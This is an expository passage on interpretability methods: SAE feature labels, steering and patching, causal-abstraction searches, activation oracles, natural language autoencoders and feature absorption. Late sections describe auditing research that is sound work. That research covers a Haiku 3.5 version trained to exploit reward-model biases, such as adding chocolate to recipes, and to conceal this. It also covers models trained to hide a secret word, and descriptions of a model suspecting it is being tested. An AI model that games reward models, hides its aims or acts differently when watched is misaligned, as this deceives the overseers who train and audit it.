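Patching whole components swaps everything that differs between two prompts, while patching along a direction swaps a single number. That number comes from a real prompt, so it stays within its normal range. Steering has no such limit, and researchers often push a feature well beyond any value it takes on ordinary text.

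None of these edits shows which label is correct, because several labels can predict the same effect, as in the example of a feature that raises the logits of Arabic characters.

### Editing a feature without losing the rest

SAE features need extra care because an SAE rebuilds activations only approximately. Lamsiyah and colleagues write the activation as $h = b + Dz + e$. Here $z$ lists how active each feature is, the columns of $D$ are the features' directions, $b$ is a constant offset, and $e$ is the error, the part of the activation that the SAE fails to rebuild. To change the feature activations from $z$ to $z'$, they recommend adding only the difference:

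$$h' = h + D(z' - z).$$

This edit keeps $e$. Replacing the whole activation with the SAE's version, $b + Dz'$, makes the intended change but also deletes $e$.

Suppose the activation is (5, 2, 1) and a logit equals the sum of the three numbers, 8. The SAE has a feature along the first axis with activation 4 and one along the second with activation 2. Its offset is zero, so it reconstructs the activation as (4, 2, 0), leaving an error of (1, 0, 1). Deleting the second feature while keeping the error gives (5, 0, 1), and the logit falls by 2. Deleting it and replacing the whole activation with the SAE's reconstruction gives (4, 0, 0), and the logit falls by 4. Half of that drop comes from losing the error, which would have lowered the logit by 2 even if we had left both features alone.

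Even when the error is kept, the edited activation may be one the model could never produce. Lamsiyah and colleagues suggest further checks, such as adding a random direction of the same length, using values that the feature takes naturally, and measuring effects on unrelated outputs. The same steering strength can also move the activation by different amounts in different SAEs. If one SAE's directions are twice as long as another's, setting a feature to 5 moves the activation twice as far.

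### Labels based on what a feature does

If a label is supposed to predict the effect of steering, it makes sense to write it from the feature's effects. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, compared three sources of evidence for labels:

- **MaxAct** uses the feature's top-activating examples, like most automated pipelines.
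- **VocabProj** multiplies the feature's direction $v_f$ by the unembedding matrix, $w = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(v_f)$, and lists the tokens with the highest and lowest scores.
- **TokenChange** holds the feature at a high value on 32 random passages and lists the tokens whose logits change most.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues used a language model to turn each kind of evidence into a label, then tested each label in two ways. For the input test, another model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. The label passed if the first five activated the feature more on average. For the output test, they steered the model with the feature and with each of two random features, producing three sets of texts. The label passed if a judge model matched it to the right set, which would happen a third of the time by chance.

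On residual-stream SAE features in Gemma-2-2B, MaxAct labels passed the output test 49.2% of the time, compared with 56.5% for VocabProj and 54.9% for TokenChange. On the input test, MaxAct labels passed about 57% of the time, and labels based on both output methods together passed 53.1% of the time. Giving the labelling model the top examples plus evidence from either output method raised the input pass rate to 67%. The best combinations also passed the output test about 66% of the time for residual-stream features. Evidence about a feature's effects therefore improved predictions of what activates it as well as what it does.

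For neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the top examples had a much bigger advantage on the input test (85.6%, against 71.2% for VocabProj and 74% for TokenChange). But VocabProj needs only one matrix multiplication, so it may be worth using where searching a large dataset for examples would take too much compute. It can't describe a feature that tracks something other than words, such as position in the text.

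Gur-Arieh and colleagues also read the MaxAct and VocabProj labels of 100 features that had passed both tests. The two labels were similar for 41 features. For 23, the VocabProj label was a more general version of the MaxAct label, and for another 23 the two labels described different but compatible aspects of the feature. For example, one feature was active on sentences about business competition and promoted words about war, which fits phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". The labels of the remaining 13 had no clear relation.

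The output evidence also helped activate features that had seemed dead because no passage in a dataset activated them. Prompts built from the two output methods activated 62% of the dead residual-stream features tested and 9.1% of the dead MLP features. This is weaker evidence for the labels than it sounds, because Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried about 1,600 prompts per feature, and most of the successes came from a single token after the marker that opens every text. Sentences written to fit the labels activated only 70 of the 576 revived features.

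Both tests are easy to pass. The invented "French text" feature that really responded to Paris would pass the input test, because French sentences activated it slightly more than English ones on the same topic. In the output test, the judge only has to distinguish a feature from two random ones, so the test can't reveal when one label fits many features.

### Five coffee features and one tennis feature

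In January 2026, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt examined this problem in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*. They used public SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B with about 32,000 features per layer, and first reproduced the kind of result Templeton and colleagues had reported for Claude. A layer 18 feature labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese. Given "My favorite drink is", the model normally wrote about margaritas and mojitos, but turning up the feature made it write about coffee.

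Layer 18 had four other features with labels about coffee. Ronge and colleagues chose ten terms to fit each of the five labels, such as "Pinot Noir" for a feature labelled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee". They then measured how active all five features were on each list. If the labels captured real differences, each list should have most strongly activated the feature it was chosen for. This happened for only two of the five lists. On the terms chosen for "references to coffee and its cultural significance", the feature with that label scored 1.09 after rescaling, while the general coffee feature scored 4.16.

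This test was somewhat unfair to features that depend on context. The "drinks" feature activated mainly after phrases such as "cup of" or "drank", so a list of isolated terms would barely activate it. But it also activated on "cup of poison", so its label was still wrong.

Steering helped show what some features really responded to. A layer 29 feature labelled "references to coffee" was also active on "coffin". When Ronge and colleagues turned it down and gave the model a sentence about people lowering something at a funeral, the model avoided "coffin" and used words like "casket". The feature evidently affects words beginning with "coff", whatever they mean. Similarly, turning down a feature labelled "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences" removed the word "exposure" from a passage about camera settings.

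In other cases, steering supported a label that described the feature's activations badly. Ronge and colleagues steered with the feature labelled "monetary values and financial information" and got output that fitted the label, even though the feature is most active on the marker that opens a text. Steering alone would not have revealed this mismatch.

The result can also depend on how strongly we amplify a feature. The model normally named baseball as its favourite sport. Amplifying layer 16's only tennis feature with a coefficient of 1 changed the answer to soccer, and only a coefficient of 2 produced tennis. After a single trial at the lower setting, "soccer" or "sports other than baseball" would have seemed a better label. Ronge and colleagues say they present examples rather than a representative sample, so their study shows that these failures occur but not how often.

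The size of a steering effect also depends on the prompt. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an experiment that amplified a circuit of sentiment features in Gemma-2-2B to improve its classification of film reviews. The model's F1 score rose from 45.3 to 82.5 with one prompt template and from 86.4 to 89.4 with another. Since the features were the same, the size of the effect is a poor measure of how well a label fits.

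A weak steering result doesn't refute a label either. In a benchmark for making Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer in a chosen language, directions taken from the difference between average activations scored 84.5 out of 100, while directions built from SAE features scored 42.3. The SAE edits kept the reconstruction error, so the gap isn't due to losing it. But the two methods acted at different layers, and SAEs were available for only five layers, so the comparison doesn't show that the SAE features failed to represent language.

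### Changing the answer by an unused route

Makelov, Lange and Nanda show in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that patching can change a model's answer through a part of the model that normally plays no role. This can happen even though patching uses values from real prompts, which makes it seem safer than steering.

Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first tracks a concept, such as whether Mary or John comes first in a sentence, but nothing later in the model reads it. The second affects the output but is zero on every normal prompt. One prompt gives (1, 0) and the other gives (−1, 0). If we patch the first prompt towards the second along the direction $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, the projection has to change from $1/\sqrt2$ to $-1/\sqrt2$, so the new activation is

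$$(1,0) - \frac{2}{\sqrt2}\cdot\frac{(1,1)}{\sqrt2} = (1,0) - (1,1) = (0,-1).$$

The second number is now −1, so the output changes. The direction passes two natural tests, since it tracks the concept and patching it changes the output. But in the unedited model, the concept never affects the output this way. Patching the whole activation would give (−1, 0), which leaves the output unchanged. Patching either number alone would also leave it unchanged, because the output doesn't depend on the first number and the second is the same for both prompts.

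In a model that performs the task, the concept must reach the output some other way. Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that turns an input $x$ into the hidden activation $(x, 0, x)$ and computes the output as twice the second number plus the third. Since the second number is normally 0, the output is $x$ and comes entirely from the third number. If we patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$, the activation becomes $(3, 2, 1)$ and the output becomes 5. Patching the third number gives the same output, so we can't tell from the output which of the two directions the network normally uses.

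Language models have many dimensions in which this could happen. In GPT-2 small, each MLP computes 3,072 numbers and then compresses them to 768, so the MLP's activation can vary along at least 2,304 dimensions without affecting anything later. Makelov and colleagues looked for the effect in the indirect object task, where the S-inhibition heads pass on the position of the repeated name. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the answer in the intended way. They trained one direction in the layer 8 MLP, which earlier work had found to contribute little to the task, and another in the residual stream after that layer.

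The table shows how much of the model's preference for the correct name each patch removed. At 100% the model would have no preference on average, and above 100% it would prefer the wrong name.

| Patch | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| Trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Trained direction without its unread part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Unread part alone | 0% | 13.9% |

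For the MLP, the unread part is what the compression removes. Every part of the residual stream is read by at least one later head, so Makelov and colleagues instead used the part that the three name movers do not read.

The MLP results look like the two-number example. The trained direction removed nearly half of the preference, but most of that effect depended on a part that nothing reads, and swapping the whole MLP activation slightly strengthened the preference. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones. The evidence for the residual-stream direction was much stronger. The direction was also close to the one that most strongly shifts the name movers' attention from one name to the other (cosine similarity 0.78).

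The same thing happened with facts in the larger GPT-2 XL. Patching a trained MLP direction could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but the effect disappeared when the unread part of the direction was removed, and patching the whole MLP activation had little effect. This may explain why a method that edits facts by changing an MLP's weights works even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues found that such edits closely resemble patches of this kind.

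### Are these effects illusions?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that a perfectly good direction can fail the same test. They return to the tiny network, where the third number carries the signal. Its direction is (0, 0, 1), and the output weights are (0, 2, 1). Splitting the direction into a part that these weights ignore and a part that they read gives

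$$(0,0,1) = (0,-0.4,0.8) + (0,0.4,0.2).$$

Patching from 5 into 1 along the whole direction changes the output from 1 to 5. Patching along only the part that the weights use changes it to 1.8, so 80% of the effect disappears. By this test, the direction that carries the signal would count as an illusion. Wu and colleagues argue that this is bound to be common, because nothing keeps an activation's natural variation out of the dimensions that later weights don't use. They regard the effects as facts about how networks represent information.

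They also think the evidence from language models is weak. The MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, and they interpret this as a failure to find anything. The measure in the table can also exaggerate small changes. If the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, half of the preference is lost, but the model still gives the same answer. In the factual experiment, each direction was trained and tested on a single pair of facts, so it may have learned only to return the other prompt's answer.

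Wu and colleagues repeated the search and got similar figures, with about 70% of answers changed in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. They also searched elsewhere in layer 8, where a single direction changed 11% of answers at the layer's input, 48% at the attention output and 69% at the layer's output, so attention adds most of the position signal. No single head in that layer was enough, which suggests that the signal is spread across several.

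The calculation by Wu and colleagues shows that a direction can't be rejected just because its effect disappears when the unread part is removed. The result for the whole MLP is harder to dismiss. If the MLP normally passed on the position, swapping its entire activation should have weakened the preference, but it didn't. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the MLP could contain two signals for the position that normally cancel out, but they consider this unlikely because nearly every MLP between two communicating components would then need such a pair.

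The choice between "illusion" and "hidden structure" matters less for labelling than what the label is meant to predict. The label "name position" predicts fairly well what happens when someone patches the MLP direction, but it would be wrong as a description of how the unedited model chooses a name. SAE features could have the same problem, since the encoder might detect a concept from parts of the activation that later layers don't use, while the decoder writes to parts that affect the output.

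### Searching for a named variable

Researchers can also start with a named variable and search for it, rather than labelling a direction they have already found. They write down a simple algorithm for the task, called a causal model, and look for a part of the language model's activation that behaves like one of the algorithm's variables. For example, suppose a prompt asks which continent Paris is on. If they patch in the supposed "continent" part from a prompt about Tokyo, the language model should answer "Asia", but it should still answer "French" when asked about Paris's language. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of patches after which the language model's answer matches the algorithm's.

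Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report a public competition based on this score. For Llama-3.1-8B, the results on three properties of cities and on the carried digit in two-digit addition were as follows. Each cell gives the average across layers, then the best layer, in per cent:

| Method | Continent | Country | Language | Carried digit |
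|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | 53 / 62 | 47 / 53 | 47 / 57 | 35 / 45 |
| Selected SAE features | 64 / 72 | 50 / 57 | 55 / 57 | 38 / 55 |
| DAS | 75 / 83 | 58 / 64 | 63 / 70 | 54 / 65 |
| DAS with a simple non-linear step | 84 / 89 | 70 / 79 | 72 / 79 | 53 / 65 |
| DAS with a small neural network | 83 / 89 | 70 / 78 | 72 / 79 | no entry |

Patching the whole activation did poorly because it also changed the city's other properties. SAE features did somewhat better, but worse than DAS, which is trained on the variable it is meant to find. The last two rows come from the only team that entered this part of the competition. Their additions to DAS improved the results for cities by 6 to 15 percentage points, and the simpler version did as well as the more complex one.

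Neither DAS nor the simple addition found the carried digit reliably. The low scores could mean that the methods missed it or that the model has no such variable. Feucht and colleagues found that the same model represents sums with circles of different periods, which doesn't obviously involve carrying a one.

High scores can also mislead. Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible non-linear method might itself learn to compute the variable, even if the model doesn't represent it, and they ask for further checks on the new results.

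### Why flexible maps make every algorithm fit

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that this worry is justified. Under causal abstraction, the theory behind these searches, an algorithm describes a network if some map between the two makes interventions on them match. In practice, the map $\phi$ turns an activation $h$ into a list of numbers, some of which stand for the algorithm's variable. To intervene, a researcher changes those numbers and converts the list back with $\phi^{-1}$. In DAS, $\phi$ is a rotation, but the theory allows any reversible function. Under fairly weak assumptions, the paper shows that for any network and any algorithm, some such function matches the two.

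Suppose an untrained network gives four prompts the activations 0.3, 1.1, 1.8 and 2.6, and that Mary comes first in the first and third prompts. A flexible enough map can assign 0.3 and 1.8 to "Mary first" and the others to "John first", which makes the network appear to compute the order of the names when it doesn't. The map requires different inputs to have different activations, which is one of the assumptions. When a researcher switches the variable, the reverse map only has to return an activation from which the rest of the network produces the required answer. Another assumption guarantees that such activations exist.

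The problem also appears in practice. Using non-linear maps, Sutter and colleagues reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on the indirect object task in language models with random weights. They also aligned the task's algorithm with the smallest Pythia models, which can't do the task. In a simpler task about whether pairs of inputs match, earlier work had found the first layer easier to align with the algorithm than later ones, but that difference vanished with more powerful maps.

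Restricting the map to linear functions avoids this result but relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which has known counterexamples. A linear map can still pick out the plane that contains the weekday circle, as well as a single direction, but it would miss a variable that the model encodes in a more complex, nonlinear way. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma because they see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow in the map to get a better score.

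As the Pythia models trained, simpler maps became enough for a perfect score on the indirect object task, so training does affect these results to some degree. Researchers could therefore run the same search on an untrained copy of a model to see how well the map can score without anything the model has learned.

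## Can a model be trained to put its activations into words?

Researchers can insert an activation into a language model's input and ask the model to describe it. This method doesn't use the example texts that most labels are based on. Models trained for the task have recovered facts that aren't in the prompt. But they also write fluent descriptions of things the activation doesn't contain, because they can guess from the topic or fill gaps from their own knowledge.

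### From prompting to training

In this work, the model that supplies the activation is called the target, and the model that describes it is called the verbalizer. They are usually copies of the same model, because different models represent information differently.

Patchscopes and SelfIE, two methods from 2024, need no training. Both take the target model's activation at the last token of its input and patch it into a separate prompt, such as "What is the name of the city?", which the verbalizer model then answers as usual (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, 2025).

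LatentQA, from the same year, trains the verbalizer to answer questions about activations. Its training conversations give the assistant an instruction, such as to act like a pirate, so researchers know the right answer to "What is the assistant's tone?". Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended the training to about 1 million examples of three kinds:

- questions about the assistant's instructions, from LatentQA
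- yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review is positive
- requests to predict up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the ones that produced the activations.

The oracle's prompt contains placeholder tokens. After the second layer, Karvonen and colleagues add the target's activation $v$ to the oracle's own activation $h$ at each placeholder:

$$h' = h + \|h\|\,\frac{v}{\|v\|} .$$

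If $h$ is (3, 4), which has length 5, and $v$ is (0, 10), the result is (3, 9). Doubling $v$ would not change the result, so the oracle receives the activation's direction but not its length.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, compared these methods on texts of up to 64 tokens. Each method had to answer one question about a text's main point and one about a detail, using only the activation at the last token. A judge model scored the answers from 0 to 1:

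| Method | Trained for the task | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-Small-24B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes | no | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| SelfIE | no | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Activation oracle | yes | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| LatentQA | yes | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| AVPO | yes | 0.61 | 0.59 |

AVPO, the paper's own method, first reconstructs the text from the activation without seeing the question. A separate model then answers from the reconstruction alone, so a reader can check whether the reconstruction contained the answer. Some of AVPO's lead may come from the scoring, because the judge model also supplied the rewards in AVPO's training. AVPO also became repetitive. In 28% of its reconstructions for Llama, at least half of the four-word sequences were repeated.

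### How a natural language autoencoder works

LatentQA and activation oracles learn mostly from questions or texts with known answers, but nobody knows everything an activation contains. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) avoids this problem by learning to rebuild the activation, as an SAE does, but from a passage of English instead of a few active features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained NLAs for three Claude models in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

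An NLA has two parts, both of which start as copies of the target. The verbalizer turns an activation into four or five short passages, and the reconstructor turns those passages back into an activation. Training works as follows:

1. Cut texts off at random points and record the target's activation at the last token of each.
2. Have Claude Opus 4.5 read each text and list what a language model would most need to consider in predicting the next words.
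3. Train the verbalizer to write these lists from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the lists.
4. Then let the verbalizer write its own descriptions, and have the reconstructor rebuild the activations from them.
5. Reward the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to a small error, and train the reconstructor to reduce the error further. A penalty keeps the verbalizer close to the writing style it learned in step 3.

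The verbalizer produced nonsense without the first three steps. About 95% of the training text resembled ordinary pretraining data, and the rest came from conversations with earlier Claude models.

The error is the squared distance between the original activation $h$ and the rebuilt one $\hat h$. If both have length 1, it equals $2(1-\cos\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the fraction of variance explained:

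$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\text{average of } \|h-\hat h\|^2}{\text{average of } \|h-\bar h\|^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. Suppose activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.5 from $\bar h$, and the rebuilt activations have a cosine similarity of 0.9 with the originals. The error is 0.2, so the FVE is 0.6. The NLAs typically scored 0.3 to 0.4 after step 3 and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end.

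Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used five tests to check whether the descriptions contained information that the activations should hold, such as a user's occupation when the conversation implied it. Scores on all five improved during training, though sometimes only slightly. For Claude Opus 4.6, accuracy on classification questions rose from 83% to 86%. A model that read the full text would probably do well on all five tests, so they are better for comparing NLAs than for showing that NLAs are needed.

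### Labelling an SAE feature from its direction

An SAE feature's direction lies in the same space as the activations, so a verbalizer can describe it too. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, added feature directions to the activations at one layer of a Gemma 3 model and trained the later layers to write labels for the features. The verbalizer's input includes no example texts, but they trained it on up to 48,000 labels that other models wrote from examples. They took these labels from Neuronpedia and filtered them for quality.

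They then had a judge model compare the verbalizer's labels for new features with Neuronpedia's. The best version's labels agreed with Neuronpedia's for 52% of features whose labels met the training standard and 56% of features whose labels met a stricter one. Agreement was 80.5% for low-numbered features, which this SAE's training prioritises. Without the extra training, the same model's labels agreed for only 1 to 3% of features.

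These results show that a direction contains a good deal of information about what activates a feature, even though an SAE uses a separate vector to determine when the feature is active. When Meng and colleagues trained a version that received the direction at a twentieth of the usual strength, agreement also fell, to 16–19% on the two random samples and 44.5% on the low-numbered features. But agreement with Neuronpedia can't show that the new labels are better, and the verbalizer may have learned Neuronpedia's mistakes.

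In some hand-picked cases, the verbalizer's label was clearly better than the existing one. Neuronpedia labelled one feature "lasting, enduring, eternal states", although its strongest token was always "forever", which was the label the verbalizer produced. But the verbalizer also produced fluent labels for reversed directions. When Meng and colleagues flipped the sign of a feature labelled "lessons learned", the label became "lesson plan". SAE feature activations are never negative, so there was no feature for the second label to describe.

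*SAEExplainer* takes the same input and also starts from Neuronpedia labels, but then learns from the target's activations. The model writes several labels for each feature, another model writes texts to fit each label, and training favours the label whose texts activate the feature most strongly. The table gives the percentage of texts generated from each kind of label that activated the feature, for two layers of each target:

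| Source of the label | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples, default Neuronpedia label | 21 / 28 | 34 / 28 | 38 / 16 |
| Examples, GPT-5 | 39 / 49 | 54 / 47 | 35 / 19 |
| Examples, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40 / 49 | 56 / 50 | 44 / 19 |
| Direction, activation oracle | 20 / 27 | 31 / 22 | 30 / 10 |
| Direction, SAEExplainer | 46 / 55 | 58 / 52 | 54 / 27 |

SAEExplainer beat the best example-based labels in all six cases, but the test closely resembles the reward SAEExplainer was trained on. That reward also depends only on the most strongly activating text, so a label can succeed by describing a small part of what activates the feature. For example, one label named the Dart programming language and a file from one of its packages. A text written from that label activated the feature at 136, above Neuronpedia's recorded maximum of 81. A text written from the default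 label, which was about web development, didn't activate the feature at all. The Dart label is evidently closer, but the test doesn't show what else activates the feature.

SAEExplainer led in five of the six cases on the input test that Gur-Arieh and colleagues used, which compares sentences that should and shouldn't activate a feature. In the sixth case, the second Gemma-2-9B layer, it scored 84%, while labels that GPT-5 and Claude had written from examples scored 86%.

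### Does the answer come from the activation?

Suppose the target model is given the text "United States", and a verbalizer is asked which currency the country uses. The verbalizer could recover the country's name from the activation and then answer "dollar" using what it learned in its own training. The answer would be right even if the target had never learned what a dollar is.

Li and colleagues tested whether verbalizers needed the activations. On six kinds of fact, including currencies and athletes' sports, a verbalizer trained with LatentQA answered 64% of questions about Llama's activations correctly, and Patchscopes answered 38%. An ordinary copy of Llama that read the text also answered 64%. They also trained a model to reconstruct the text from the activations, and answering from the reconstruction worked about as well as LatentQA on most of the six tasks. These questions therefore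 can't be used to tell whether a verbalizer reports anything that Llama added to its input.

To separate the target's knowledge from the verbalizer's, Li and colleagues invented people and trained the target on their biographies. The prompts then gave only a person's name. In one version, the facts fitted common associations with the name. In another, they shuffled the facts among the people, and in a third they made up the countries, foods and other answers too. These are the accuracies for each person's country of origin:

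| Facts that the target learned | LatentQA | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical for the name | 72% | 17% | 36% |
| Shuffled | 3% | 9% | 2% |
| Made-up answers | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When the target had learned the shuffled facts, the verbalizers' answers matched the original, stereotypical facts better than the shuffled ones. The verbalizers seem to have guessed from the name.

Li and colleagues also reversed the experiment by teaching the made-up facts to the verbalizer but not to the target. A faithful verbalizer should have scored zero, but the LatentQA version gave the made-up answers 12 to 45% of the time, depending on the question. Some of these matches would have been lucky guesses, because each question had at most ten possible answers, but the verbalizer was still describing knowledge that the target didn't have.

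The low scores on shuffled facts are only partly due to the verbalizers. When Karvonen and colleagues trained models on similar biographies, the models answered more than 80% of open questions about the people but did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions. The activation for a name may therefore contain little of the information the model can give about the person.

### Recovering facts that the prompt doesn't contain

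Broader training helped with the shuffled facts. The oracles for open models answered about 14% of questions correctly, compared with 5% without training, and the oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%.

A secret-word game provides stronger evidence that oracles use the activations. Researchers trained copies of a model to give hints about a word, such as "moon", without saying it. The oracle had not been trained on activations from these copies, and the word wasn't in the prompt. It still named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. General knowledge can't explain this result, because it doesn't include which word each copy was trained to hide.

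The oracle was still wrong most of the time, and users could not tell when to trust it. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) tested four oracles on the same game and found that they were right 17 to 65% of the time. Asking an oracle to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 did not help separate right answers from wrong ones. For a model hiding "blue", one oracle gave a confidence of 100 for both a right answer and a wrong one.

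Asking the same question twenty times worked better. The right answer came up in 75% of the samples and the wrong one in 10%. Accuracy was higher still when Torrielli and colleagues had the oracle score a list of twenty candidate words, but an auditor often won't have such a list.

### What a successful reconstruction shows

An NLA checks each description by rebuilding the activation from it. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a description can identify an activation without describing it accurately. Suppose a verbalizer always wrote "a poem about rain" for French recipes and "a letter about snow" for German ones. The reconstructor could learn which activation went with which phrase, and the reconstruction error could be as small as with accurate descriptions.

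Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their order and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so it didn't depend much on exact wording. But this doesn't answer the objection, because a wrong description can still work after it is paraphrased. If an NLA used "a poem about rain" for the French recipes, "a verse about a downpour" would identify them just as well.

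Checking the descriptions against the input text is more informative. For a text about Korean historical records, the verbalizer falsely claimed that the text named a particular source, the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok". Claims were more often true when they were about the general theme rather than names or quotations, and when they recurred at neighbouring tokens. Deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual errors. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same during training even as reconstruction improved, which supports Šekrst and Geld's argument.

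In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained NLAs on Qwen3-8B and measured how useful the descriptions were for auditing. Every score rose over the first 100 training steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions got worse at revealing when a book was written and which technique the model might be using on a maths problem. This may be because repeating the input text helps to reconstruct an activation but gives an auditor no new information.

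Fifty extra training steps, in which a judge model rewarded true claims about the text and penalised false ones, reduced the number of false claims in the descriptions. Using this reward throughout training made the descriptions vague. The reward also can't correct false claims about the model's reasoning, because nobody can check those against the text.

Interventions can test some of those claims. When Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyme for "grab it", the NLA's description at the end of the line mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced the rabbit with a mouse in the description, rebuilt activations from both versions, and steered the model with the difference. The model then rhymed with "mouse" or "house", though only about half the time. This supports the claim that the model was planning its rhyme, but adding anything about mice might have had the same effect.

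In a better test, the model had instructions that even numbers would earn a reward, and it gave an even number although the user had asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made the model give odd numbers more often, although the edit didn't mention odd numbers as the answer. Šekrst and Geld accept that the edited state affects the choice, but point out that this state could represent the instructions rather than a belief about them.

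The same ambiguity affects descriptions of a model as suspecting that it is being tested. These appeared in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never voiced suspicion. They became less common or stayed about as common when Claude rewrote the prompts to look more realistic. But the rewriting also removed cues such as multiple-choice formatting, and such formatting was enough to make the probe in Devbunova's experiment give misleading results.

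### What verbalizers have found that labels missed

Verbalizers can reveal information that the target model fails to report when asked. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age, a book's period or an essay writer's native language. With almost every wording of the question, it was more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of its activations than when it read the text. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so such tests are useful only while the target can't answer from the text.

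NLAs have also led researchers to explanations they weren't looking for. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The NLA descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, even before the prompt mentioned vodka. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect faulty training data, and they found English translations of prompts paired with answers in the original language. An activation oracle could have confirmed the suspicion only if someone had thought to ask about Russian.

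The most direct comparison between NLAs and SAE labels comes from an audit of a version of Haiku 3.5 with a hidden aim. Its training included documents about a fictional Oxford study of biases in reward models, the models that grade answers during training. It then learned to exploit those biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal this. An AI agent had to find the reason for this behaviour. It could do so with an NLA, without access to the training data. SAE features didn't reliably help, because they matched individual habits such as adding chocolate but not the idea that connected them.

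However, the NLA's verbalizer started as a copy of the model under investigation, so it had learned about the fictional study too. It might have mentioned reward-model biases in response to a recipe with chocolate because of what it had learned, just as the verbalizers of Li and colleagues supplied made-up facts. An NLA trained on a later layer counts against this explanation, because it had learned the same information but mentioned only particular biases, not reward models.

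A cleaner test would start the verbalizer from the original Haiku 3.5, which was not trained on text about the study. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that NLAs trained for an original model reconstruct the activations of lightly fine-tuned versions almost as well, so this may be practical when the two models are similar enough.

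## Are the labelled directions the model's own units, and is there a fact about what they mean?

A label can fail because its words are wrong, or because the feature it describes isn't a unit the model uses. SAEs that differ only in their random starting values divide the same activations into partly different features, so some of the divisions must come from the SAE rather than the model. Even when the unit is right, several labels may fit the evidence, and philosophers disagree about what would make one of them correct.

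### How a feature for "starts with S" misses "short"

One feature in a small dictionary often becomes several narrower features in a larger one, which researchers call feature splitting. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied it in public SAEs for Gemma-2-2B by looking for features that track a token's first letter. One SAE had separate features for tokens starting with lowercase "l" and uppercase "L". Splits like this do little harm, because each feature has an accurate label and together they cover the original concept.

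Absorption is more troublesome, and may explain why the Arabic script feature misses "al-". In one SAE, feature 6510 looked like a detector of tokens starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It did not activate on "short", although the model could spell the word and a probe on the same activations detected its first letter. Feature 1085, which responds to "short", "SHORT" and other variants of the word, activated instead.

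Feature 1085 also carried information about the first letter. Its direction overlapped with the probe's "starts with S" direction only a fifth as much as the main feature's did, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount. Deleting it affected the model's spelling of "short" far more than deleting any other feature. After Chanin and colleagues removed the "starts with S" part from feature 1085's direction, deleting the feature had no significant effect.

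The sparsity penalty causes this. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" have perpendicular directions of length 1, and the activation for "short" contains both at strength 1. With a separate feature for each, the total activity is 2. A single feature pointing midway between them can rebuild the same activation with an activity of √2, or about 1.41. The SAE therefore lowers its loss by giving "short" a combined feature and switching off the general "starts with S" feature for that word.

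Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data made from four perpendicular directions. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one direction occurred only together with a second, the SAE's feature for the second switched off whenever the first was present, and its feature for the first pointed along the sum of the two.

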